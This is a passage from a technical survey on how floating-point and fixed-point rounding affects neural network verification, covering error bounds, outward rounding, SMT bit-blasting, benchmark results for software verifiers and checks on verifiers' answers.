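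Implementations can differ in how they treat very small numbers, as well as in format and order. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces results below the normal range with zero in binary32 and binary64, and offers no supported way to turn this off. A proof that assumes gradual underflow therefore does not strictly apply to a network running in TensorFlow.

### An honest developer and a suspicious auditor

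At the usual perturbation sizes, rounding poses little risk to a network trained in the ordinary way and run in binary32. Jia and Rinard's results matter if strangers can supply inputs, because their attack needed no access to the weights during training. But their counterexamples lie close to the network's decision boundary, so an attacker would achieve much the same by slightly exceeding the allowed perturbation.

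Lower precision leaves less room for error. The largest binary16 perturbation in Murray's results, 9 × 10^-3, is only about one-sixteenth of the standard perturbation size for the photograph classifier. Properties with strict limits, such as y < 2 in the example network, can fail in any format.

An auditor who does not trust the supplier cannot rely on accuracy tests or real-arithmetic verification, because an altered network can pass both. Gradient attacks do not reliably detect the alteration either. On Zombori and colleagues' altered classifier, projected gradient descent succeeded for more than 30% of images and a second attack for more than 90%. After a small modification to the hidden component, both attacks succeeded for less than 3% of images, the same as on the original network.

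Inspecting the weights may help, since Szász and colleagues admit that the very large values in their networks are easy to spot. But Zombori and colleagues showed that a supplier can make such values much harder to spot. Hardware also matters. Möller and colleagues found that a supplier can make the same model give different answers on different graphics processors.

The auditor therefore needs to approve the network together with the environment it will run in. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers state which implementations their results cover. Szász and colleagues expect that sound verification of deployed networks will need strong assumptions about the environment, and they consider a deterministic environment a great advantage. If the supplier later changes the library, the batch size or the processor, the auditor has to check whether the proof still applies.

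## Making the bounds cover rounding error

To prove a property of the deployed network, a verifier must account for how far the computed output can be from the real-valued one for any allowed input. It can widen its bounds at each operation so that they always contain the computed value. Alternatively, as in the earlier examples, it can prove the property over the real numbers with a margin larger than the total rounding error. Both approaches start from the same model of a single rounding.

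### The rounding error of a weighted sum

Write fl(x op y) for the computed result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The standard model from the first section, with an extra term for very small results, is

fl(x op y) = (x op y)·(1 + d) + e, with |d| ≤ u and |e| ≤ m.

The term e matters only for products and quotients below the normal range, and m is 2^-150 in binary32. For a runtime that replaces results below the normal range with zero, Murray raises m to 2^-126 and applies the term to sums as well. The larger value is still tiny, and a proof that uses it holds for both kinds of runtime.

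The model also assumes that no result overflows, which means exceeding the format's largest finite number.

A pre-activation adds up n products of a weight and an input. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one in the multiplication and up to n − 1 in the additions. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, use a standard lemma for such chains. If nu < 1, then n roundings multiply a value by a factor between 1 − γ_n and 1 + γ_n, where

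γ_n = nu / (1 − nu).

Apart from the negligible terms e, the error of the whole sum is therefore at most

γ_n · (|w1·h1| + … + |wn·hn|).

Adding the bias requires one more rounding. The bound holds for every evaluation order because each product goes through at most n roundings in any order.

The error bound depends on the size of the terms, not their sum. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, the formula allows an error of about 6, although the exact result is 1. The bound also depends on the format. With 784 inputs, γ_n is about 0.00005 in binary32 but 0.62 in binary16. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, nu is 1.5 in binary16, so the lemma does not apply. Murray uses the slightly tighter factor (1 + u)^n − 1, which is defined for every n, but here that factor is about 3.5, which allows an error several times as large as the terms.

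These are worst cases, and rounding errors usually cancel partly. Beuzeville and colleagues also give a probabilistic bound that replaces n with a multiple of √n. It assumes that each error averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were. For 784 inputs, the factor falls from about 784u to about 140u, and the chance that a given product's error exceeds the new bound is less than one in 100,000. This bound predicts typical errors better, but a proof has to cover every allowed input, including one an attacker has chosen so that the errors add up.

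### The example network

The weights of the example network are 1 and −1, so its products are exact and only its three additions round. Since a and b lie between −2 and 2, rounding each introduces an error of at most 2u. The ReLU adds no error and does not enlarge existing error. Each computed ReLU output is at most 2, so their sum is at most 4 and rounding it introduces an error of at most 4u. The total is at most 8u, or about 4.8 × 10^-7 in binary32. The earlier figure of 3 × 2^-24 is smaller because it was calculated from the actual gaps between floating-point numbers, whereas 8u requires only bounds on the size of each sum.

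The branch-and-bound proof of y ≤ 2 leaves a margin of 0.5, so y ≤ 2.5 also holds for the binary32 program. No value exceeds 4, so nothing can overflow. The same argument works even in binary16, where 8u is about 0.004.

It does not work for y ≤ 2, which is also true in binary32 but leaves no margin to subtract from.

### Rounding the verifier's own bounds outwards

A verifier that calculates in floating point also has to use outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. For x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^-24, the sum a = x1 + x2 gets the binary32 interval [1, 1 + 2^-23], which contains both the exact value and the computed value of 1.

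PyRAT uses outward rounding on CPUs. Tsao and Talbot report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that its GPU mode does not, because it relies on PyTorch, which does not let a program choose the rounding direction.

Tsao and Talbot also point out that tools with outward rounding often pass difficult cases to an integer-programming solver, whose rounding may be unsound. Their solver, JET, keeps outward rounding throughout the search and runs on a graphics processor. It treats each layer as a set of equations and works forwards and backwards through them to narrow the interval of every variable. If this does not settle the question, it divides the box and repeats this on the parts. It does not divide boxes narrower than 10^-6, so it can return "unknown".

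On the example network, narrowing alone is enough. Suppose y ≥ 2.5:

| Step | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Each ReLU output is at most 2 | both outputs are at least 0.5, so a ≥ 0.5 and b ≥ 0.5 |
| x2 = a − x1 and x2 = x1 − b, with x1 ≤ 1 | x2 lies in [−0.5, 0.5] |
| a = x1 + x2 and b = x1 − x2 | a ≤ 1.5 and b ≤ 1.5 |
| The outputs must still add up to 2.5 | a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 |
| The same equations for x2 | x2 = 0 |
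| x1 ≤ 1 | a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1, so y ≤ 2, a contradiction |

Every number in this table is exact in binary32, so outward rounding does not widen any of the intervals. The proof concerns the real-valued network, and the margin of 0.5 extends it to the binary32 program.

Outward rounding alone guarantees only that the bounds hold for the real-valued network. Szász and colleagues proved a guarantee for the program's own results, but it applies only when the format and order of operations match.

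### Covering other orders of addition

GPUPoly is designed to cover every order in which the floating-point operations could run. Like DeepZ, it replaces each coefficient in its bounds with a small interval and rounds outwards. Müller and colleagues also move each term of every sum to the next representable number in the direction that loosens the bound. This treatment of rounding doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles its floating-point operations. It also rules out standard matrix libraries, which do not support directed rounding.

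The size of the widening step depends on the precision in which GPUPoly runs, so an analysis in binary64 covers a binary64 program, but a binary32 program requires an analysis in binary32. Murray examined the code and reports that it widens each product once but makes no extra allowance for the additions. Murray accepts the claim that this covers every order, but did not check it.

A sum from the previous section casts doubt on that claim. If a binary32 program adds nine 1s to 2^24 one at a time, the total stays at 2^24. Suppose GPUPoly adds the 1s first. Its lower bound for their sum is just under 9, and widening lowers the large term to 2^24 − 1. Adding these gives just under 2^24 + 8, which rounds down to 2^24 + 6, so the program's result lies below the bound. With only two 1s, the lower bound would be 2^24 and the widening would be enough.

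The dot-product formula does cover the program's result. With ten terms, it allows an error of about 10 around the exact sum of 2^24 + 9, so its lower bound is about 2^24 − 1. The formula is therefore a safer basis for a proof that must hold for any summation order, although it is often very pessimistic.

The Szeged group that built the order-dependent networks is also developing a verifier. In February 2026, Szász announced two versions, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*. In the slides, Szász describes them as the only verifiers that can bound the hidden components in those networks, but gives no algorithm or measurements. A paper was still in preparation.

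### Rounding in an integer program

An integer program can also allow for rounding. In *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced FMIPVerify, which represents floating-point arithmetic with intervals of real numbers. They report that it verifies the robustness of floating-point ReLU networks significantly better than MIPVerify. According to Murray, they tested it on digit and clothing images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's own.

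In the example, such an encoding could let the computed value of a differ from x1 + x2 by up to 2u, do the same for b, and allow 4u for the final sum. The largest possible y would then be 2 + 8u. Gurobi's default tolerance of 10^-6 is about twice 8u in binary32, so a solver with that tolerance could introduce more error than the encoding accounts for, and its answer needs checking even if the encoding is sound.

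### Subtracting the error from a real-arithmetic margin

Murray leaves the real-arithmetic analysis unchanged and adds a separate bound on rounding error. The method builds on Tobler and colleagues' check from the previous section, which requires the correct label's score to exceed every other score by a margin of more than L·ε, where L is the margin's Lipschitz constant.

Choosing a larger L would not account for rounding. In the example, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2^-24, the computed a is 1. The next binary32 value of x2 is only 2^-47 larger, but with it a rounds up to 1 + 2^-23. The output changes by 2^24 times as much as the input, although over the real numbers both change by the same amount. Because rounding can cause a jump of fixed size however close two inputs are, the rounded function has no useful Lipschitz constant. A largest ratio does exist, since a format has finitely many numbers,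 but it would be far too large to prove anything.

Murray therefore uses the Lipschitz constant only for the real-valued network. The argument compares the original input x with any input x' at most ε away:

1. The computed margin at x' is at least the real margin at x' minus a rounding bound E_ball, which holds for every input within ε of x.
2. The real margin at x' is at least the real margin at x minus L·ε.
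3. The real margin at x is at least the computed margin at x minus a rounding bound E_ctr for that one input.

The network is robust around x if, for every other label,

computed margin at x > L·ε + E_ctr + E_ball.

The rounding bounds come from a layer-by-layer calculation. Let r_i be a bound on the length of the vector h_i of layer i's outputs, and D_i a bound on the distance between the computed and exact vectors. Write ‖W_i‖ for the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and |W_i| for the matrix of absolute weights. If layer i has n inputs, then, without biases and negligible terms,

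r_i = ‖W_i‖ · r_(i−1)

D_i ≈ ‖W_i‖ · D_(i−1) + (n + 1)·u · ‖ |W_i| ‖ · r_(i−1).

The first term of D_i is the error from earlier layers, scaled by layer i, and the second is the new rounding error from layer i. The calculation starts with D_0 = 0 because the program receives its input exactly.

The error model holds only if no sum overflows, but ruling out overflow requires a bound on the computed values, including their error. Murray avoids circularity by alternating between bounding the error and checking for overflow, layer by layer. The error bound for one layer gives the largest sum that the next layer can compute. If that sum is below the format's limit, the error model holds in that layer too.

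In the example, the input square fits inside a disc of radius √2 around the origin, so r_0 = √2. The first weight matrix has norm √2, and its matrix of absolute values has norm 2. This gives D_1 ≈ 3u · 2 · √2 ≈ 8.5u and r_1 = 2. The output layer has norm √2, so the bound on the error in y is √2 · 8.5u + 3u · √2 · 2, or about 20.5u. The table compares it with the simpler bounds:

| How the error in y is bounded | Bound | In binary32 |
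|---|---|---|
| Actual gaps between floating-point numbers | 3u | 1.8 × 10^-7 |
| Largest size of each sum | 8u | 4.8 × 10^-7 |
| Dot-product formula, which also charges for the exact products | about 16u | 9.5 × 10^-7 |
| Murray's layer-by-layer calculation | about 20.5u | 1.2 × 10^-6 |

All four are negligible next to a margin of 0.5, but the Lipschitz method still does not prove y ≤ 2.5. Its constant for the whole network is √2 · √2 = 2, and y is 0 at the origin, so it gives y ≤ 2·√2 ≈ 2.83 over the disc. y reaches this bound at (√2, 0), which is in the disc but outside the square.

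The calculation needs an upper bound on each spectral norm, since a norm that is slightly too small would make the proof unsound. A simple bound is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but on Murray's networks it was 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer. Gram iteration tightens this bound by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm. After k such steps, one applies the simple bound to the result and takes the square root k times. For the example's first layer, this gives 2, then 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48, approaching √2 ≈ 1.41 from above. Tobler and colleagues did this with exact fractions, which took tens of hours for a CIFAR-10 network. Murray uses binary64 and adds a bound on the rounding error at each step, which reduces the time to 19.5 seconds.

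### Measuring part of the error

The worst-case bounds can be much larger than the actual errors. Before deployment, a developer can bound the binary32 error for a particular image by running the binary32 network and a binary64 copy on it. The binary32 error in the last hidden layer is at most the distance between the two results there plus the small worst-case error of the binary64 run.

Murray measures the length of each layer's output at the original image and adds the most that a change of ε could contribute, so that the total covers every input within ε. This total replaces r_i. The network's real outputs are usually much shorter than the worst case, so the rounding bounds shrink but remain valid.

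### How many proofs survive

The method rejected every false proof that Murray's searches had found, including those at tiny perturbation sizes. It proved nothing about the deliberately altered networks at the standard perturbation sizes, because those networks' rounding errors are too large.

Accounting for rounding can stop a verifier from proving some true properties, and for ordinary use, how many it loses matters more. Murray compared the method with GPUPoly's implementation of DeepPoly on five image classifiers. The table gives verified accuracy in per cent.

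| Classifier | Murray, real arithmetic | Murray, binary32 | Murray, binary32 with measurements | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, binary32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
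| Characters, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

The two tools proved different properties. Murray's method allows any change within a Euclidean ball, while GPUPoly allows each pixel to change independently within a box. Murray chose boxes that fit inside the balls, so GPUPoly had the easier task. For CIFAR-10, the ball has a radius of 0.141 and the box allows each value to change by about 0.0025. The fairest comparison is therefore between each tool's binary32 result and its own result in real arithmetic.

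The last column probably also overstates how much GPUPoly can prove. Run entirely in binary32, GPUPoly proved almost nothing on four of the five classifiers, partly because its own calculations became too imprecise. For that column, Murray instead kept GPUPoly's calculations in binary64 and widened only the products by the binary32 rounding error. This omits most of the rounding in the network's additions, so the figures do not represent sound proofs about the binary32 networks.

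Murray attributes the difference to how the errors accumulate. DeepPoly widens every product in its back-substitution to allow for rounding, and these allowances compound with the depth and width of the network. Murray's method adds a single error term to the margin, and that term grows only with the norms of the layers. All five networks were trained to keep their Lipschitz constants small, which probably favours Murray's method. On ordinarily trained networks, the global Lipschitz constant may be too large for the method to prove anything, even if rounding is ignored.

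CIFAR-10 lost the most under Murray's method because its inputs are long relative to the perturbation. The network's size doesn't explain the loss, since the 62-class character classifier has the same hidden layers and lost less than one percentage point. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while the margin needed in real arithmetic, L·ε, grows with the perturbation. The largest allowed input is 207 times as long as the perturbation for CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the characters. The average rounding allowance for CIFAR-10 was slightly larger than the average L·ε, so the check needed about twice the margin required in real arithmetic.

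Width also matters, but less. On a physics data set with 28 inputs, Murray widened the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons. The share of test points that the method could no longer prove robust because of rounding rose from 0.42% to 5.93%. With measurements, that share was at most 1.4%.

In binary64, accounting for rounding did not stop either tool from proving any property of the image classifiers that it could prove before. A user who can deploy in binary64 can therefore account for rounding and still prove almost all the same properties.

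Neither tool proved anything in binary16. Many accelerators multiply binary16 numbers but add the products in binary32, which causes much smaller errors than Murray's model assumes. Error bounds for this kind of arithmetic already exist, and Murray suggests adding them to the method in future work.

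## Verifying the floating-point code bit by bit

The property y ≤ 2 is true for the binary32 version of the example network but leaves no margin for a bound on rounding error. An exact method can still prove it, because it calculates each rounded result instead of bounding its error. The user writes the network as a program, and an SMT solver interprets every addition and multiplication according to IEEE 754. A proof then applies to that program, provided the compiler and hardware preserve its arithmetic.

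### From the network to a formula

SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, has a standard form for such programs. In that form, the earlier property "y < 2 whenever x1 < 1" looks like this:

```
float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
__VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= -1.0f && x1 < 1.0f);
__VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= -1.0f && x2 <= 1.0f);
float a = x1 + x2;
float b = x1 - x2;
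float y = fmaxf(a, 0.0f) + fmaxf(b, 0.0f);
if (y >= 2.0f) reach_error();
```

The first two lines allow any binary32 value, and the assumptions discard runs outside the input box. The property fails if some remaining run reaches the last call. An arbitrary float can be infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of an operation such as 0/0). Comparisons such as < and ≥ are false whenever one side is NaN, so these assumptions exclude it. If the program instead stopped when x1 < −1 or x1 ≥ 1, it would continue when x1 is NaN.

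Bounded model checkers such as CBMC and ESBMC unroll the program's loops and turn each assignment into an equation. They can write these equations in the SMT theory of floating-point arithmetic. Rümmer and Wahl first proposed this theory in 2010, and Tinelli and Brain wrote the current version. It has a type for each floating-point format, and its arithmetic operations take the rounding mode as an argument. The line for `a` becomes `(= a (fp.add RNE x1 x2))`, where `RNE` means rounding to nearest with ties to even.

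### One addition as a Boolean circuit

Most solvers then bit-blast the formula, which means they translate it into circuits of "and", "or" and "not" gates and pass these to a SAT solver. According to *An efficient constraint based framework for handling floating point SMT problems* (2020), Brillout and colleagues introduced this method for floating-point programs in CBMC, and Z3, MathSAT and CVC4 later adopted it. *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (Gadelha, Cordeiro and Nicole, 2020) describes the four stages that ESBMC uses. The table shows these stages for a = x1 + x2, with x1 = 1 − 2^-24 and x2 = 1.

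| Stage | What the circuit does | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Unpack | Splits each number into sign, exponent and significand, and restores the leading 1 that the format leaves out | x1 = 1.11…1 × 2^-1 (23 ones after the point), x2 = 1.00…0 × 2^0 |
| Operate | Shifts one significand until the exponents match, then adds, with three extra bits | 0.11…1 + 1.00…0 = 1.11…1 (24 ones after the point) |
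| Round | Cuts the sum back to 24 bits | a tie with an odd last bit, so it rounds up to 10.00…0 |
| Pack | Joins the three parts again | 1.00…0 × 2^1 = 2 |

The same steps give b = −2^-24 and y = 2, the violation found earlier.

The table shows a shift of one place, but the circuit has to work for every pair of inputs. To shift a 27-bit significand by any distance, it needs five layers that shift by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places. Each layer has a two-way switch for each bit, which makes 135 switches before the addition starts. When the signs differ, leading digits may cancel, so a second shifter has to move the result back to the left. The circuit also needs gates for rounding, overflow and the special values, all to encode an addition that is one linear equation over the real numbers.

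Multiplication is worse because two 24-bit significands produce 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, which the circuit must add up. In binary64 there are 2,809. *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026) confirms that circuit size grows faster than linearly with the bit width and with the nesting of operations.

### One ReLU, and a whole layer

The ReLU, by contrast, is almost free. Each bit of the output is the matching bit of z, combined by "and" with the opposite of z's sign bit. If z is negative, every output bit becomes 0, and otherwise z passes through unchanged. (C's fmaxf also returns 0 when z is NaN, so an exact translation needs one more test.)

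Fixing the phase of every ReLU leaves a linear program over the reals, but not in floating-point arithmetic. Each rounded sum is a step function that jumps whenever its last bit changes, and the solver has to track individual carries.

For a digit classifier with 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons and 10 outputs, an encoding over the reals needs 106 linear equations with 52,544 weights in total. A binary32 encoding needs 52,544 multiplications and almost as many additions, each rounded separately. The multiplications expand to about 30 million one-bit products. Because the weights are constants, the solver can drop the products for their zero bits, but many millions remain.

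Some solvers avoid circuits. MathSAT also offers one that propagates intervals of floating-point numbers and learns clauses. *parSAT* (2025) runs several search methods in parallel. It is a semi-decision procedure, so it can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists. GradSAT, introduced in *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization*, turns the search into a continuous optimisation problem, much as gradient attacks do. *TorchLean* instead defines the core binary32 operations inside the proof assistant Lean, so that a user can both run them and prove theorems about them. These proofs do not establish that the hardware matches the definitions.

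### A function that decreases only in binary32

SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), is a good case for bit-level reasoning, because it uses only operations that the SMT theory defines exactly. The two inputs in the earlier counterexample from Manino and colleagues lie only three steps of 2^-20 apart. Working through the floats in between shows why the computed value falls:

| x | Exact 1 + x | Computed 1 + x | Computed SoftSign |
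|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 2^-20 | 16 + 2^-20 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2 × 2^-20 | 16 + 2 × 2^-20 | 16 + 2 × 2^-20 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3 × 2^-20 | 16 + 3 × 2^-20 | 16 + 4 × 2^-20 | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4 × 2^-20 | 16 + 4 × 2^-20 | 16 + 4 × 2^-20 | 0.9375 |

Floats just above 16 are twice as far apart as those just below it, so every second value of 1 + x is a rounding tie. The denominator rounds down in the second row, which makes the quotient too large, and up in the fourth, which makes the quotient too small. The exact function rises by less than 10^-7 over the whole table, too little to offset these errors.

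### How well software verifiers cope

SoftSign is one of the functions in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs that Manino and colleagues first published in 2025. Of these programs, 450 are safe and 462 are unsafe, and they range from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues determined most of the correct answers without using a verifier. They tested functions of one input on all 2^32 floats, and they built other networks so that the answer was known in advance.

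For two groups of networks, they relied on results from the VNN-COMP neural network verifiers, which reason over the reals. Those tools had refuted 208 properties, but two had to be dropped because none of their reported counterexamples violated the property in the C version.

They ran eight verifiers, using the versions entered in SV-COMP 2024. Each program had a limit of 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory.

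| Verifier | Safe, correct | Unsafe, correct | Safe, wrong | Unsafe, wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

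On average, a verifier answered 11% of the programs correctly and 3% incorrectly. More than a fifth of definite verdicts were wrong. Nearly all the wrong verdicts came within a few seconds, while the correct ones were spread more evenly over the 900 seconds.

CBMC gave 371 correct answers to ESBMC's 162, but it also gave 121 wrong ones. These were all false alarms, so its 66 proofs were all correct. ESBMC made no errors, but it ran out of time on 539 programs and out of memory on 211. ESBMC would have been slightly more useful for proofs and CBMC much more useful for finding bugs, although each bug CBMC reported would need checking.

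An exact theory of arithmetic does not protect users from bugs in the rest of the verifier. ESBMC's clean record comes from one version, and Manino and colleagues, who all help develop the tool, also tested older and newer ones. The 2023 version returned 210 false proofs and 85 false alarms. An error in one of its algorithms caused a large share of the false proofs, and nobody noticed it until the first NeuroCodeBench appeared. The 2025 version answered 231 programs correctly but returned ten false proofs, and the 2026 version answered 114 with no errors.

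Most of the successes were on small programs. On average, a verifier solved 42% of the programs that contain a single layer with 2 to 10 inputs, but fewer than 10% of the programs in each group of complete networks. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 reinforcement-learning programs, whose networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons, and no other tool solved any of them. No tool solved any of the 35 programs about networks that estimate probability densities.

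### What the maths libraries changed

A ReLU needs only a comparison, but tanh and the sigmoid call functions from C's standard maths library. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) notes that SMT solvers do not support such transcendental functions. The C99 standard also leaves the accuracy of the library to the implementer, so it does not determine the functions' exact results.

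For most of these calls, CBMC assumes that the function can return any float, sometimes within a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for cosine. This keeps proofs sound but allows combinations of inputs and outputs that no real library would produce, which causes many of the false alarms.

Manino and colleagues therefore added the C source code of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, to the programs. The table shows correct and wrong verdicts over all 912 programs.

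| Verifier | No library code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 correct, 121 wrong | 354 correct, 25 wrong | 375 correct, 69 wrong |
| Pinaka | 115 correct, 82 wrong | 123 correct, 5 wrong | 112 correct, 24 wrong |
| ESBMC | 162 correct, 0 wrong | 147 correct, 3 wrong | 131 correct, 0 wrong |
| PeSCo | 49 correct, 10 wrong | 46 correct, 45 wrong | 48 correct, 10 wrong |
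| CPAChecker | 37 correct, 0 wrong | 46 correct, 17 wrong | 39 correct, 0 wrong |

CBMC and Pinaka lost most of their false alarms with MUSL and kept nearly all their correct answers. ESBMC already uses parts of MUSL internally, so adding the library mainly gave it more code to analyse. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned no verdict on any program with either library. The libraries therefore made two tools more reliable but did not make many more programs solvable. A proof obtained this way also depends on the deployed program using the same library.

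CBMC also reported 24 false counterexamples in a group of pure ReLU networks that encode logic puzzles and call no maths functions, so missing maths functions do not explain all of its errors. When Manino and colleagues ran these networks on the reported inputs, the outputs did not violate the property.

### Fixed-point networks

Many small devices run quantised networks, which use integers of a few bits in place of floats. In fixed-point arithmetic with F fractional bits, the integer n stands for n / 2^F, so all representable numbers are equally far apart. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, define each neuron by three steps:

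1. Add up the integer products of weights and inputs, plus the bias.
2. Shift the sum right by a fixed number of places and drop the remainder, which rounds it down.
3. Replace negative results with 0 and results above a fixed maximum with that maximum.

The sum is exact if the register is wide enough, usually 32 bits. The order of addition then makes no difference, and each neuron rounds once instead of after every operation. The circuits need no logic for alignment or special values.

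With four fractional bits, the example network does not round, because its weights are 1 and −1. The condition x1 < 1 means x1 ≤ 15/16, and the largest possible y is 31/16, at x2 = 1 or x2 = −1. The property y < 2, which fails in binary32, is therefore true in this much coarser format. There are only 1,056 input pairs, so one could test them all.

Quantisation can also break a property. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) gives a network that computes x1 − x2 + 1 for x1 between 2.09375 and 3 and x2 between 0.5 and 1. In real arithmetic, its output is at least 2.09375. With four fractional bits, 2.09375 is 33.5 sixteenths and rounds down to 33 sixteenths, so the output can fall to 2.0625.

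### Bit-vectors or integer programming

Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner had already translated such networks into formulas about bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. Henzinger and colleagues made the formulas smaller. They used interval bounds to remove branches of the activation function that no input can reach and to give each variable only as many bits as it needs. They also reused multiplications, for example by shifting 3·x one place to get 6·x.

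The test used the digit classifier described above, with 6-bit numbers, and allowed every input to change by up to ε units. For ε = 1, the new encoding solved all 99 images and the old one solved 92. For ε = 4, the new encoding solved 54 of 97 and the old one solved one. The median time for solved images fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all the gain came from the bounds. The new encoding solved 318 images in total, but only 88 without the simplified activation functions, compared with 315 without the shorter variables and 316 without the reused multiplications.

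Mistry and colleagues use mixed-integer programming instead. Their main difficulty was the rounding shift, because integer programs have no such operation. If v is the value after division, they introduce an integer r with

v − s ≤ r ≤ v,

where the constant s is slightly less than 1. For v = 13.75 and s = 0.75, the only integer in the range is 13, as it should be. The choice of s matters. With s = 0.5 no integer would fit, the program would have no solution, and the verifier would report a false proof.

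The encoding sets s to 1 − 2^-2B for B-bit numbers. With 16 bits, s is only about 2 × 10^-10 below 1, far less than the error of 10^-6 that Gurobi tolerates by default. Gurobi could then accept a value of r that is one too small and report a false counterexample. With 8 bits, which most of the tests used, the gap of 1.5 × 10^-5 is wide enough. The encoding also assumes that results too large for the format stop at the maximum, so it does not cover hardware on which they wrap around to negative numbers. Bit-vectors can represent this wraparound directly.

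On Henzinger and colleagues' two classifiers, for digits and clothing, the integer program solved all 800 queries in under 6 seconds each on average. Mistry and colleagues list 288 timeouts for the bit-vector method, but they seem to have subtracted the 512 queries that Henzinger and colleagues reported as solved from 800. Henzinger and colleagues had checked only 655 queries, so the method failed on 143. The two methods had similar median times, at 4 to 6 seconds, so the advantage of integer programming is in the hard cases.

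The integer program also scales better with more bits and more neurons. On a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and 8-bit numbers, it solved 92 of 100 queries within an hour on one thread and all 100 on eight, while an older bit-vector encoding solved none. On quantised ACAS Xu networks, the bit-vector encoding did better. It timed out on only 5 of 180 queries, while the integer program timed out on 40 with one thread and 20 with eight. Mistry and colleagues do not use bounds to remove stable neurons beforehand, which would probably help.

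Other work extends both approaches. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) covers activation functions other than the ReLU. *QVIP* (2022), by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, also uses integer linear programming. In the extreme case of binarised networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, verification reduces to a plain SAT problem. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) formulates it as an integer program instead.

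### Whether rounding makes the problem harder in theory

Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard, but *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that this depends on how one states the problem. For properties made up of linear inequalities, such as robustness and the ACAS Xu properties, verification is NP-complete, as it is over the reals.

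The harder result holds only under two unusual conditions. The property must refer to individual bits, and the number of bits must be a separate input, written as an ordinary number. A width of 1,000,000 takes seven digits to write but produces numbers a million bits long. For a network with a fixed format, verifying even properties about individual bits is NP-complete.

(Katz and colleagues' original proof for the real-valued case had a gap. Manino and colleagues point out that its condition for forcing inputs close to 0 or 1 in fact holds for every value in between. Sälzer and Lange later supplied a correct proof.)

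Alsmann and colleagues conclude that sound tools for quantised networks are feasible without any asymptotic overhead. That is encouraging, but NP-completeness is a poor guide to running time, since it covers both a problem with 106 linear equations and one with 30 million one-bit products. In their analysis, when the width is a separate input and the property refers to bits, fixed-point verification is PSPACE-complete, while the exact complexity for floating point with exponents of any length is still unknown. The obstacle is the alignment step in floating-point addition, which may have to shift a significand by an enormous number of places.

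## Checking the verifier's answer

Verifiers are large programs, and their bugs can go unnoticed for a long time, as happened with the bug behind ESBMC's false proofs. Their verdicts therefore need independent checks. Running the network once on the reported input is enough to check a sat verdict, but checking an unsat verdict requires a record of the verifier's whole proof.

### Running the counterexample

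The user should run a reported counterexample through the deployed network, using the same library, number format and batch size as in deployment. If the output is acceptable, another input may still violate the property, so the user should treat the verdict as "unknown".

VNN-COMP has no deployed network to run, so its organisers use a fixed reference program, ONNX Runtime, which is a standard program for executing ONNX files. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that reports a violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the report on the previous year's competition by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), includes the same rule. The organisers ignore the output the tool reports and recompute it from the input.

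Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it violated the specification's constraints by no more than a fixed tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues point out, loosening the constraints changes the problem, because a query with no solution may then have one. Suppose the property is y ≤ 2 in the example network and the tolerance is 10^-4. The input (1.00002, 0) is just outside the square and gives y = 2.00004, so it would have passed as a counterexample. Another tool could correctly prove y ≤ 2, and the organisers would have had to accept both answers.

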